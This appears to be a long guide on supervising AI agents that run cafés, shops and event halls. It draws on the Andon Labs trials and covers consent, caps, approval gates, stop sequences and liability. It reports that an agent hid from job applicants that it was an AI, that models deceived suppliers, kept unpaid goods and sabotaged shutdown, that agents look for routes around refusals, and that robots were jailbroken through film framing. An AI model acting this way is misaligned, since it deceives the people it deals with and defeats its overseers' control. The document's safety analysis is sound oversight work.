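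The most revealing failure developed over months. Luna wrote an employee handbook with an attendance policy, but the handbook then "disappeared from Luna's memory", in Andon Labs' words. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but never took formal action, because it no longer had the policy that set out when to do so. As a result, the shop was left locked. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the store stayed closed for hours and lost sales.

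People at Andon Labs were involved in a dismissal that newspapers attributed to an AI, Luna. They asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then to assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

This intervention protected the employee but complicated the experiment, because nobody can now tell what Luna would have done without it. Perhaps the lateness would have continued until the money ran out. An honest account of a trial has to list such interventions, and Andon Labs did disclose this one.

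The handbook is a different kind of memory problem from Mona's. Someone can check a past order by counting what is in the kitchen, but no count would reveal a missing rule. Such rules belong in the harness or in instructions that the agent receives every time it wakes, where they can't drop out unnoticed.

Luna has not made money either. In April the founders told Good Morning America that it had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, and that rent was around $7,500 a month. Axel Backlund, the other founder, said that Luna could do each task individually but that "something more strategic" might be missing. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports no customers in September.

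### What people hide about devices

In both of these trials, and with the vending machines before them, people did most of the physical work. Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that his aim is a business without human decision-makers, which still needs people for physical tasks. But workers who can refuse an instruction are also making decisions. The baristas overruled the manager when they declined to put eggs in the oven, whereas a robot and a connected oven might have carried out the instruction.

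People also fix problems quietly, which keeps the café open but makes the agent look more capable than it is. If an order fails and a barista takes sandwiches off the menu, customers just get a slightly worse lunch. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that during a visit in June, the phone for talking to Mona was dead, so a barista passed on the questions.

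A good record in a café staffed by people is very little evidence of how an agent will perform when it controls a lock or a cold room. The trials don't show whether a command can reach a lock late, or whether a thermometer can repeat an old reading for an hour. Human staff also cause some problems that devices don't. Luna, an AI agent, once approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew the approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. A lock has no motive to do this, but it can also carry out a permission that the agent has withdrawn if the withdrawal never reaches it.

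In November 2026, the Chinese robot maker Agibot came closer to filling this gap with a 24-hour shop staffed by robots. A shop like that can produce the missing figures, such as how often a robot drops something, blocks an aisle or waits for rescue. Those figures would be useful only if the operator also counted every time a person stepped in, including anyone steering a robot from another room. The trial would also have to measure whether the software orders enough drinks at the right time, since a robot's reliability in handing them over doesn't show this.

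### People who never agreed to take part

A greeting tells customers in Stockholm that an AI runs the café. The staff also know, and Andon Labs employs them directly, with guaranteed pay. Other people could not choose whether to deal with the AI. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it, and police staff had to deal with the imaginary street.

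Willison considers this unethical. He thinks experiments that take up the time of people who haven't opted in should keep a human operator in charge of every outgoing action that affects others. He finds these cases much worse than an unwanted email, because the supplier has to deal with a mistake that no person checked before it went out.

An agent's first wrong order is like the muddled orders that suppliers receive from human customers every day and charge for handling. But a human café owner who has to write an apologetic email loses time and feels embarrassed, and so soon learns to check orders. An agent loses almost nothing by sending a fourth "EMERGENCY" message. The police are in a weaker position than suppliers because they can't turn away a troublesome customer.

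Job applicants in San Francisco had more at stake. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of Andon Labs' launch post, reports that Luna did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them.

Andon Labs argues that AI will soon manage people in ordinary businesses, and that somebody should find out what goes wrong while the stakes are low. Hanna Petersson says in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* that the café's purpose is to see which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. The argument has considerable merit, because a simulation probably would not have produced the egg conversation, and a company that tested in private might never have told anybody about the handbook.

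Still, the argument supports running trials in public but doesn't justify sending emails unchecked. Andon Labs could have phoned the bakery beforehand and had a person read each message before it was sent. The trial would have lost some realism, since a supplier who knows about the agent may check its orders more carefully, but almost no information about the agent's own mistakes, because the log would still contain every "EMERGENCY" message Mona tried to send. Willison has the stronger argument, at least for the first months of a trial, when nobody knows how often the agent will be wrong.

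The objection still applies to newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived suppliers in a simulated vending business, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In a real trial, an agent that behaved this way would be cheating a real company.

Andon Labs has since run a trial with stricter rules, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three of the latest models each started five businesses with a website and $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, among other conditions (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, about $2,700 in total, and the worst lost $503. Strangers lost little time, because customers had to come to the business first.

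### A protocol for the hall

Suppose the hall's agent has passed its simulated tests, and the owner wants to try it at six real events before trusting it with a dinner for 40. The first event should be low-risk, such as coffee and biscuits for ten people. The second can include chilled food.

**Consent.** The owner lists everybody the agent may contact or affect, and asks for their consent where possible. The supplier should know that an AI places the orders, whom to phone when one looks odd, and that it can withdraw at any time without losing the hall's business. The owner should also offer to pay for time that the agent wastes. Guests can read about the trial in their invitation and choose not to come. Some people can't agree in advance, such as an official who receives an application or a neighbour who gets a misdirected parcel. A person should read and send every message to them. The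 agent must never hide that it is an AI, even if the hall loses a waiter as a result.

**Caps.** The €700 limit on the agent's card applies to each order, so the trial needs its own limit, perhaps €1,500 for all six events. The agent's actions need limits too. It might send a supplier one correction per order, after which the organiser takes over, and call out the caretaker at most twice a day. An order for more than three of any item per guest, whether eggs or napkins, should wait for a person's approval. This crude rule would have caught most of the unwanted goods on Mona's shelf. It will also hold up a legitimate order for 200 paper cups, which will take the organiser a minute to approve.

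Each day, before the agent may order anything, somebody counts the stock already in the hall. The person should count without seeing the agent's figure, because people are tempted to copy a number that looks about right. Counting a few dozen items takes ten minutes. Automating the count may not be worth the trouble yet. *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the chain scrapped an AI counting tool after introducing it nationwide. The difference between the count and the agent's record is also one of the most useful results of the trial. If it grows from event to event, the agent's records are becoming less accurate, even though every dinner has gone well so far.

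**Criteria for stopping.** The owner writes these down before the first event, when nobody is yet proud of the agent or keen to save a dinner. Some should end the trial at once:

- Chilled food above 5°C reaches a table.
- The street door stands open with nobody responsible in the building.
- The agent gets round a cap or conceals something from a person.

Other stopping criteria need a count, such as two events in a row where the caretaker had to rescue the dinner. Someone other than the builder should decide whether a criterion applies. Stopping also has to be affordable. Andon Labs' three-year lease commits it to about $270,000 in rent if the rent stays at $7,500 a month, which gives it a strong reason to let a struggling trial continue. The hall's owner should be able to hand any event back to the organiser with just a phone call.

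Profit is a poor measure of success. In the 15-business trial, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, though it sold nothing. A hall agent could likewise get a perfect safety record by refusing every delivery. The owner should count completed events alongside failures.

At the first three events, the caretaker can operate the lock and the cold room by hand on the agent's instructions, and note in an incident log what a machine would have done each time. That way, the caretaker's good sense protects the event without hiding the agent's errors.

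| Agent's instruction | What happened | Who put it right | What a device would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door at 14:00 for a delivery that had moved to 16:00 | The caretaker saw no van and left it shut | Caretaker | Opened an empty hall to the street |
| Switch off the cold room after a "delivery failed" email | The caretaker had just put the boxes in, and refused | Caretaker | Let the food get warm |
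| Order 40 packets of biscuits for ten guests | The quantity limit stopped the order | Organiser | Not applicable |

Suppose the agent gives 50 instructions for the lock and the cold room at these three events, and the caretaker changes or refuses four. Even if all three events went well, up to 8% of the instructions would have gone wrong if devices had carried them out. The owner should fix the causes before connecting the real lock. Slow sensors and lost messages will remain untested until the devices take over at the fourth event.

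Whoever keeps the log should write down what happened before deciding what to call it. *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, shows why. Its summary says that no direct harm has occurred, but its explanation says that the café directly led to violations of labour rights. Fortune reports that the café passed its Swedish labour inspection, so readers get three different answers about what happened to the baristas. Without a log written on the day, even simple facts become uncertain, as the different dates given for Luna's unstaffed shop suggest. Andon Labs gives the weight of the canned tomatoes as 22.5 kg and Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* gives it as 15 kg, though both figures may have been right at different times.

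### What a handful of trials can't settle

Andon Labs's café and shop are closer to case studies than to the controlled experiments the company calls them, because neither has a comparison group. Mona, which runs on Gemini, sells coffee in a quiet part of Stockholm, while Luna, which runs on Claude, sells candles in San Francisco. If one had made a profit, the model, the city, the rent or the staff could have been the reason. Lukas Petersson's remark about a human boss may well be right, but there is no similar shop with a human boss to check it against.

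The public also sees only a selection of the stories. An order of eggs for a café with no stove gets more attention than a month of correct milk orders, and the company that chooses what to publish also sells its expertise in testing agents. So nobody outside the company can work out an error rate, and the order for 6,000 napkins might be one mistake in 50 orders or one in 500.

Rare harm is the hardest to judge. If the café had traded for 200 days without making anybody ill, the risk by the rule of three could still be as high as 1.5% a day, or about five days of illness a year. Even that limit assumes that every day was a fair test, but a café with fewer than ten purchases a day gives its agent few opportunities to make anyone ill.

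A single café could still produce much better evidence by alternating between the agent and a human manager. Over ten weeks, each would run one week of every pair, with a coin toss deciding who goes first. The staff, menu and suppliers would stay the same, and the café would record missed orders, food thrown away and corrections by staff. If the two managers were equally good, the agent would do worse in all five pairs only (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the time. The café would also have to count its stock at each changeover, so that neither manager gets credit for supplies the other bought. The design would miss effects that build up slowly, such as a bakery's growing frustration with both managers.

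## Supervising, approving and stopping the agent

After the hall's agent has passed its trial, somebody still has to watch it during the event. That will usually be the organiser, who also has a seating plan to finish and checks a phone every fifteen minutes. Someone this busy will catch a problem only if it is visible at a glance.

### One timeline for both halves

A hybrid agent's work is usually recorded in separate places. The mailbox and the supplier's website hold the messages and orders, and the building's control app holds the sensor readings and device commands. Each log can look normal even when the actions together are dangerous. For example, the agent might defrost the cold room before a delivery and then let the van come early.

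| Time | Separate log | Event | Agent's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | Control app | The agent starts defrosting the cold room, which takes an hour | The room is empty until 14:00 |
| 13:02 | Mailbox | The supplier asks whether the van may come at 13:25 | None |
| 13:03 | Mailbox | The agent agrees | The caretaker is in the hall and can take the boxes |
| 13:20 | Control app | The cold room is at 9°C | Normal during defrosting |

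Someone reading the joint log can see that €600 of chilled food is about to go into a room at 9°C. This isn't visible from the mailbox alone, which shows a helpful reply to a supplier, or from the control app alone, which shows routine maintenance of an empty room.

The reasons are as useful as the events. Defrosting made sense while the room was due to stay empty until 14:00, but the agent's reply at 13:03 meant it would not. If the software links each reason to the fact behind it, it can flag the defrosting as soon as the delivery time changes, 22 minutes before the van arrives. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary permission systems evaluate each request by itself. They would therefore miss this problem.

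A complete log can still be hard to use. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

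| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

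Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per display, the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could easily be chance. It didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two displays. Still, the organiser is in a hurry, and a statement is quicker to read than a log. For the defrosting, it could be: "Food arrives at 13:25. The cold room is at 9°C and will not be ready before 14:00."

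The software should build this statement from events that the harness and the devices recorded. Hossain and colleagues never use the agent's account of its work. They also distinguish "unknown" from "allowed", so that a missing reading isn't treated as a good one. The hall's log can keep the agent's reasons if it labels them as the agent's own.

A joint log reduces the privacy of the people in it, since it also records when the caretaker arrived and how quickly they answered. The owner should tell the caretaker what the log contains and delete the log after, say, a month unless something went wrong.

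### Where to put the approval gates

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates failures by how far the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether anyone could notice in time. In a hall, it is usually enough to ask whether the action can be undone, how much harm it could do and how many people it affects.

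| Action | Can it be undone? | Worst likely harm | Who is affected | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the heating by 2°C | Yes | Some wasted gas | Nobody | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Order €20 of napkins | Mostly | €20 | Organiser | Nobody, within the card's limit | Not applicable |
| Keep the food order past 09:00 | Not without a fee | €300 | Organiser | Organiser | Keep it only if the cold room has passed its test |
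| Confirm receipt, which releases payment | No | €600 | Organiser | Organiser, with the caretaker's photo | Wait |
| Email the final details to the guests | No | Guests go to the wrong place | 40 guests | Organiser | Do not send |
| Let the food go to the tables | No | Illness | 40 guests | Caretaker, with a thermometer | Keep the food back |

The last column matters because an approval gate can also cause a hazard. If the agent needed consent to lock the door or restart the cooling and nobody answered the phone, the hall would stay open or the food would stay warm. Actions that make things safer should therefore need no approval. Letting a deadline pass involves no tool call that could trigger the gate, so a timer has to trigger it at 09:00.

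The organiser also needs more choices than yes or no. Tallam lists six: pausing an action, passing it to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the action, postponing it and rolling it back. If the agent asks to order 80 portions, the organiser should be able to change the number to 40 instead of refusing and waiting for another proposal.

### Sixty approvals or four

Suppose the agent takes 60 actions on Saturday and only the four at the bottom of the table cannot be undone. The owner could require consent for all 60 or only for those four. The comparison below uses reading times from Hossain and colleagues and assumes the organiser takes five minutes to notice each request.

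| | All 60 actions | Only the four |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 short prompts at 16.3 s: 16 minutes | 4 full prompts at 33.2 s: 2 minutes |
| Time the agent spends waiting | 5 hours | 20 minutes |
| Chance of catching a dangerous request late in the day | About 5% | About 17% |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people refuse an agent's dangerous requests. Claude Code is a programming agent that, by default, used to ask its user before running many commands. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers reviewed a series of these requests, one of which the experimenters had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

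Four approvals are clearly better than 60, because the organiser has time to read four, and waiting five hours for 60 would wreck the timetable. The owner gives up the chance to stop mistakes among the other 56 actions, but at a detection rate of 13.6% the organiser would have caught only about one in seven of those mistakes. Spending caps and compensating actions can limit the damage they cause.

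But 17% is still a terrible rate for an approval step that is supposed to keep spoiled fish off the tables. The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and an organiser with 40 guests may be more careful. On the other hand, an organiser who has approved 30 good dinners in a row has no reason to be suspicious. The volunteers with the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues had a reason, since half of all requests were unsafe, and this is partly why they refused 76% of the unsafe ones.

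### The case against relying on approvals

Approvals are weaker when people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even if it is wrong (automation bias) or pay less attention as requests repeat (approval fatigue). Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

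Asking users for approval less often may not be enough. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

- People who had to approve all 18 actions let through 40% of the seven.
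- People who saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out let through 46%.
- People who first wrote their own rules let through 67% of those that the rules referred back to them.

Some of these actions were fairly harmless, and most people in every group approved a phone call to the airport. The results are compatible with Anthropic's, because fatigue may only set in after dozens of prompts, but they show that a short list doesn't make people judge well. People who wrote rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140, which only postponed the decision. Their 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered, so the hall's owner should write firm prohibitions where possible. The organiser's feelings about the arrangement don't indicate whether it works, since people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

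Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Software can check the agent's commands in place of a person. An automated reviewer from Anthropic, which sells the product, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. That version received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not argue it into a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls a person.

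Hossain and colleagues' software also worked well as an automatic gate. With it, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. But when some events were missing from the software's records and it blocked every doubtful case, the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks. Much of what happens in a hall is never recorded, so software used this way would probably block the hall's agent often.

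The four actions should still need approval, but approving them should require more than a tap on a screen. Before the food goes out, the caretaker should have to type in the temperature of the fish, which takes a minute. People may also pay more attention to whole plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger. Even so, the organiser could spend five minutes reviewing the day's plan at 08:30, when it is still easy to change.

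### Why stopping the agent is not enough

On another Saturday, the agent sends the supplier three contradictory messages in ten minutes, and at 13:45 the organiser decides to stop it. The van is 15 minutes away, the robot is mopping the entrance, and the heating is on. The software is due to email the guests at 15:00, and a timer will unlock the street door for the florist at 16:00. The agent has paid for ice and received no reply. The caretaker is on the way with instructions to take in 12 boxes.

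All of this continues after the model stops producing text. If the agent had opened a hall door whose lock has no 90-second limit, that door would stay open too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, compares this with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls. Plants therefore shut down in a fixed order. A stopped agent similarly leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and somebody has to close each one. The European Union's AI Act requires that certain high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not settle what counts as one.

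For a hybrid agent, a safe state is a condition in which the place and all open orders can be left without harm if the agent stops. It has to cover both halves:

| | Safe state at 13:45 |
|---|---|
| Street door | Locked from outside, opens by hand from inside |
| Cold room | Running at 2°C to 5°C, because food is on its way |
| Heating | Running on its own thermostat |
| Robot | Still, and clear of doorways |
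| Orders | A named person is responsible for each one |
| Payments | Nothing more goes out, and the ice is listed as "unknown" |
| Messages | Scheduled ones wait, and people who relied on earlier ones know whom to call |

The right column changes during the day. At 08:00, with no food in the building, the cold room could be off. The same check is needed after dinner, even if everything went well. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a hazard can persist after a task has succeeded, so the final check should include leaving appliances safe and handing over to a person.

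### The stop sequence

1. **13:45: freeze the agent.** The organiser presses "stop". The harness refuses further tool calls and suspends the agent's passwords and card. The sensors, the cold-room alarm and the log keep running.
2. **13:45: hold the room.** Ordinary software deletes the lock's timer and sends the robot to the nearest clear spot. The cold room and the heating keep their settings.
3. **13:46: hold the messages.** The 15:00 email stays in the outbox.
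4. **13:47: phone the caretaker.** The organiser explains that the agent is off, that the job of taking in the boxes still stands, and that all further instructions will come by phone.
5. **13:50: phone the supplier.** The organiser confirms one order of 12 boxes, withdraws the agent's three messages and gives the driver a number to call. The ice seller and the florist come next.
6. **13:55: check the hall.** The caretaker measures the cold room, tries the street door and puts a sign by the wet floor.
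7. **14:00 to 14:30: take in the food.** If the caretaker is late, the driver keeps the boxes in the refrigerated van. If the driver can't wait, the organiser refuses the delivery.

The order of these steps keeps the agent from adding to the confusion while people sort it out. Cutting the power to the building would be faster, but it would let the cold room warm up and might leave the robot stuck in a doorway. Cancelling all open orders would cost at least €300 and leave 40 people without dinner.

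The organiser takes over the orders, payments and messages, and the caretaker takes over the hall. The owner is the deputy for both. All three need to be able to get the keys, phone numbers and passwords without the agent. The handover is complete when the caretaker and the organiser have each said what they are now responsible for.

This works only if somebody is available, so the agent should check that before starting anything risky. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a precise version of this idea for robots. They define *V*(*x*) as the probability that a robot starting its emergency routine in state *x* will reach a stable stance within a set time, without a fall or collision. A state counts as stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a threshold *α*. A program trained in simulation continuously estimates *V* and triggers the emergency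 routine before the robot enters a state that isn't stoppable.

In the hall example, suppose the organiser answers the phone within ten minutes 90% of the time and the caretaker 80% of the time, independently. Either can prevent a failed delivery by taking it in or asking the driver to wait. The chance that at least one answers in time is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%, but it falls to 90% if the caretaker is away. With a threshold of 95%, the agent could accept an early van when both can be called, but not when the caretaker is away.

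Before restarting the agent, somebody should find out why it sent the contradictory messages. After the restart, the agent should treat everything in its records as out of date.

### Who can press "stop"

The stop has to work on the software around the model, because telling the model to stop may not be enough. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those experiments used artificial situations and models from 2025, and Perez puts the rate in a more realistic test at about 16%. An agent can also be too easy to stop. One shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Suspending the agent's credentials works regardless of what the model produces, and a password on the remote stop prevents strangers from using it.

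The hall, however, needs a red button that anyone can press without a password. Perez describes a kitchen where an agent lets an oven overheat and the only person present is a child without an account. The button should halt the robot and hold all new commands from the agent, but leave the cold room running and not cancel any orders. Pressing it by mistake would then cause a delay of a few minutes.

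People also have to know what the stop button is for. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing after he fell. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign made the difference, but putting up a sign in the hall and telling the waiters what the button does would take almost no effort.

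### Protections that work without the model

Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, and his colleagues got robots to plan dangerous acts by presenting the request as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as good places for a bomb. Barez concludes in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that robots need safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

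The hall needs four protections of this kind:

- **A thermostatic cut-off** switches a heater off when it gets too hot, whatever the agent has requested. A simple mechanical switch is best because nobody can change it over a network. Perez describes malware, found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.
- **A keep-out zone** stops the cleaning robot from entering the stairs or the kitchen. A physical barrier is more reliable than a line on the robot's map, which may be wrong after somebody moves the furniture.
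- **An emergency stop** has to suit the machine. A low cleaning robot can simply lose power. A humanoid would fall, so it needs a routine that first brings it to a stable stance. Robots that run on a learned model may also need special training to stop. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several such models refused a prohibited task at the start but still finished it if it was already under way. Its remedy teaches the robot to keep holding the object instead.
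- **Checked limits on commands** are already in place for the cold room, which accepts only 2°C to 5°C.

Each protection needs the right response to a failure. The heater should switch off if its control fails, while the cold room should keep cooling if it loses contact with the agent. The owner should include these failures when testing the safeguards.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for robots' responses to hazards, says a robot should hand over to a person when damage is continuing, the situation is irreversible or the robot has no reliable remedy of its own. A cleaning robot that has knocked over a bottle of oil should stop and call the caretaker, since mopping would probably spread the oil.

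### What engineers can guarantee

In their September 2026 survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan find that the more directly a model controls a machine, the less engineers can guarantee. Guarantees are strongest when the model only helps design a controller that engineers verify before use. They are weaker when the model adjusts the settings of a proven controller, and weakest when it directly commands the machine's movements.

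A safety filter between the model and the machine can restore some certainty by changing each command as little as necessary to keep the machine within safe limits. Engineers describe the safe states with a function *h* that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands for which *h* shrinks no faster than *k* × *h*, where *k* is a constant, so the permitted speed towards the edge falls to zero as the machine approaches it.

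Suppose the cleaning robot must stay at least one metre from people. If *d* is its distance from the nearest person in metres, then *h* = *d* − 1, and its speed towards that person may be at most *k*(*d* − 1). With *k* = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance from the person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

If the agent orders the robot to cross the room at 1 m/s, the filter slows the robot down near a guest, whatever the agent's reason. The guarantee holds only if the distance is correct, the motors respond as expected and the guest stands still. If guests can walk towards the robot, the calculation has to include their speed.

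No such guarantee exists for an order or an email. Engineers can calculate how a robot's distance changes with its speed, but no equation predicts what a supplier or 40 guests will do after reading a message. A small error can also have a large effect, as when one extra zero turns an order for 40 portions into an order for 400. And while a filter can slow a robot down again a moment later, it can't change or recall an email that has been sent.

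The card's fixed €700 limit guarantees that no single purchase exceeds that amount, but not that the organiser wanted what the agent bought. Checks on meaning, such as the one by Hossain and colleagues, reduce mistakes but don't rule them out. The owner can therefore rely on engineered limits for the robot and the cold room, but needs caps, delays and human oversight for purchases and messages.

### What workers can refuse and correct

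The caretaker may be the first to notice that something is wrong. According to Perez, employees in the United States may refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. After a refinery fire in 2012, California went further by allowing any refinery employee to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one.

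A hall can use a broader rule, because pausing preparations for a dinner does far less harm than halting a refinery. The caretaker, the waiters and the driver should be able to refuse any instruction from the agent that seems unsafe, without losing pay. The baristas needed the same freedom when they declined to put eggs in an oven.

The refusal also has to stop the agent from getting the task done another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person denies them permission. If the caretaker refuses to carry boxes across a wet floor, the agent might hire a stranger on RentAHuman instead. The software should therefore block the task for everybody until the organiser has spoken to the caretaker. This will sometimes delay a safe job, but the organiser can resolve that with a phone call.

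Workers also need a human contact. The phone number on the wall should reach the organiser or the owner throughout the event. A waiter who has cut a hand or who disputes the hours on a payslip should be able to speak to a person without going through the agent first.

Finally, the caretaker needs to be able to correct the agent's records directly from a phone, for example when the log places the boxes in the cold room but the caretaker finds them in the back room. The agent must not overwrite the correction until somebody has looked again. The log should keep both entries, since the caretaker can be mistaken too. When the correction concerns food, the software should also alert the organiser, because the boxes may already have been warm for an hour.

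## Deciding who answers for the harm

Suppose the organiser of a Saturday anniversary party, a private person, asks the agent for bread, hard cheese and fruit, but it orders €600 of chilled seafood. At 15:00 a dip in the mains voltage trips the cold room's compressor, which someone has to restart by hand. The thermometer has lost its radio link and keeps repeating its last reading, 4°C. The agent treats this reading as current and tells the caretaker that the food is fine. The caretaker skips the check with a hand thermometer, and eight guests fall ill.

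Contract and payment rules determine who bears the €600 cost of the order. The eight guests' claims are a separate legal matter and depend on product liability, food law and ordinary negligence.

### The wrong order

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe the supplier anything. National contract law decides when its order binds the user, because no EU-wide rule does. Somebody who gives software an account, a card and permission to buy will usually be bound by its orders, because they look normal to the seller. The Star's *'Agentic commerce'*, from May 2026, reports that buying through an agent is probably lawful in many countries, but that nobody has settled who is liable when the agent orders the wrong product.

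The organiser's best argument is that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. Under a model law that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, the other party can't rely on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. It would help the organiser with an order for 4,000 portions, but not with an order of seafood for 40, which looks like any other party order.

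Consumers in the EU can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, and since 19 June 2026 online shops have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. This right doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly or catering for a fixed date, so the organiser could return 40 new plates but not the fish. A company wouldn't have this right for the plates either. The fish could be cancelled only under the supplier's own terms, which allowed free cancellation until 09:00.

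The remaining option is a claim against the agent's provider because its service did not do what the contract promised. Providers may try to exclude liability for such losses in their terms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

### Was the payment authorised?

EU payment law protects people mainly against payments they did not authorise. The 2015 Payment Services Directive still applies in 2026, although the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody stole the card details, and the whole loss if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

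| What happened | Was it unauthorised? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys seafood instead of cheese | No, the organiser let it buy food with this card | The organiser, unless the provider broke its contract |
| A thief copies the card number and buys a television | Yes | The bank, apart from up to €50 |
| A forged email leads the agent to pay a stranger | Disputed | It depends on how far the organiser's consent went |

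Signed purchase mandates could help with the disputed row. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for the exact goods and price. A user who won't be there signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit. The signature is cryptographic, so anyone can check later whether somebody altered the text.

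The protocol is a technical standard, not a law, so a mandate is only evidence of what the user agreed to. If the organiser signed "food for 40, up to €700, delivered on Saturday afternoon", the seafood order complied. If the mandate also said "nothing that needs chilling", the order violated it, and the organiser has a much better case against whoever ignored the condition. Following that condition would also have kept the seafood out of the hall, so it is more useful here than the price limit.

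### What the guests can claim

The guests' strongest claims come under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so a guest has to prove the defect, the illness and the link between them, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and an AI system's developer counts as a manufacturer.

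A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. This matters a great deal for a hybrid agent, because a provider that lets its agent read thermometers should expect some of them to repeat old readings. Warnings in the manual cannot make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer also stays liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

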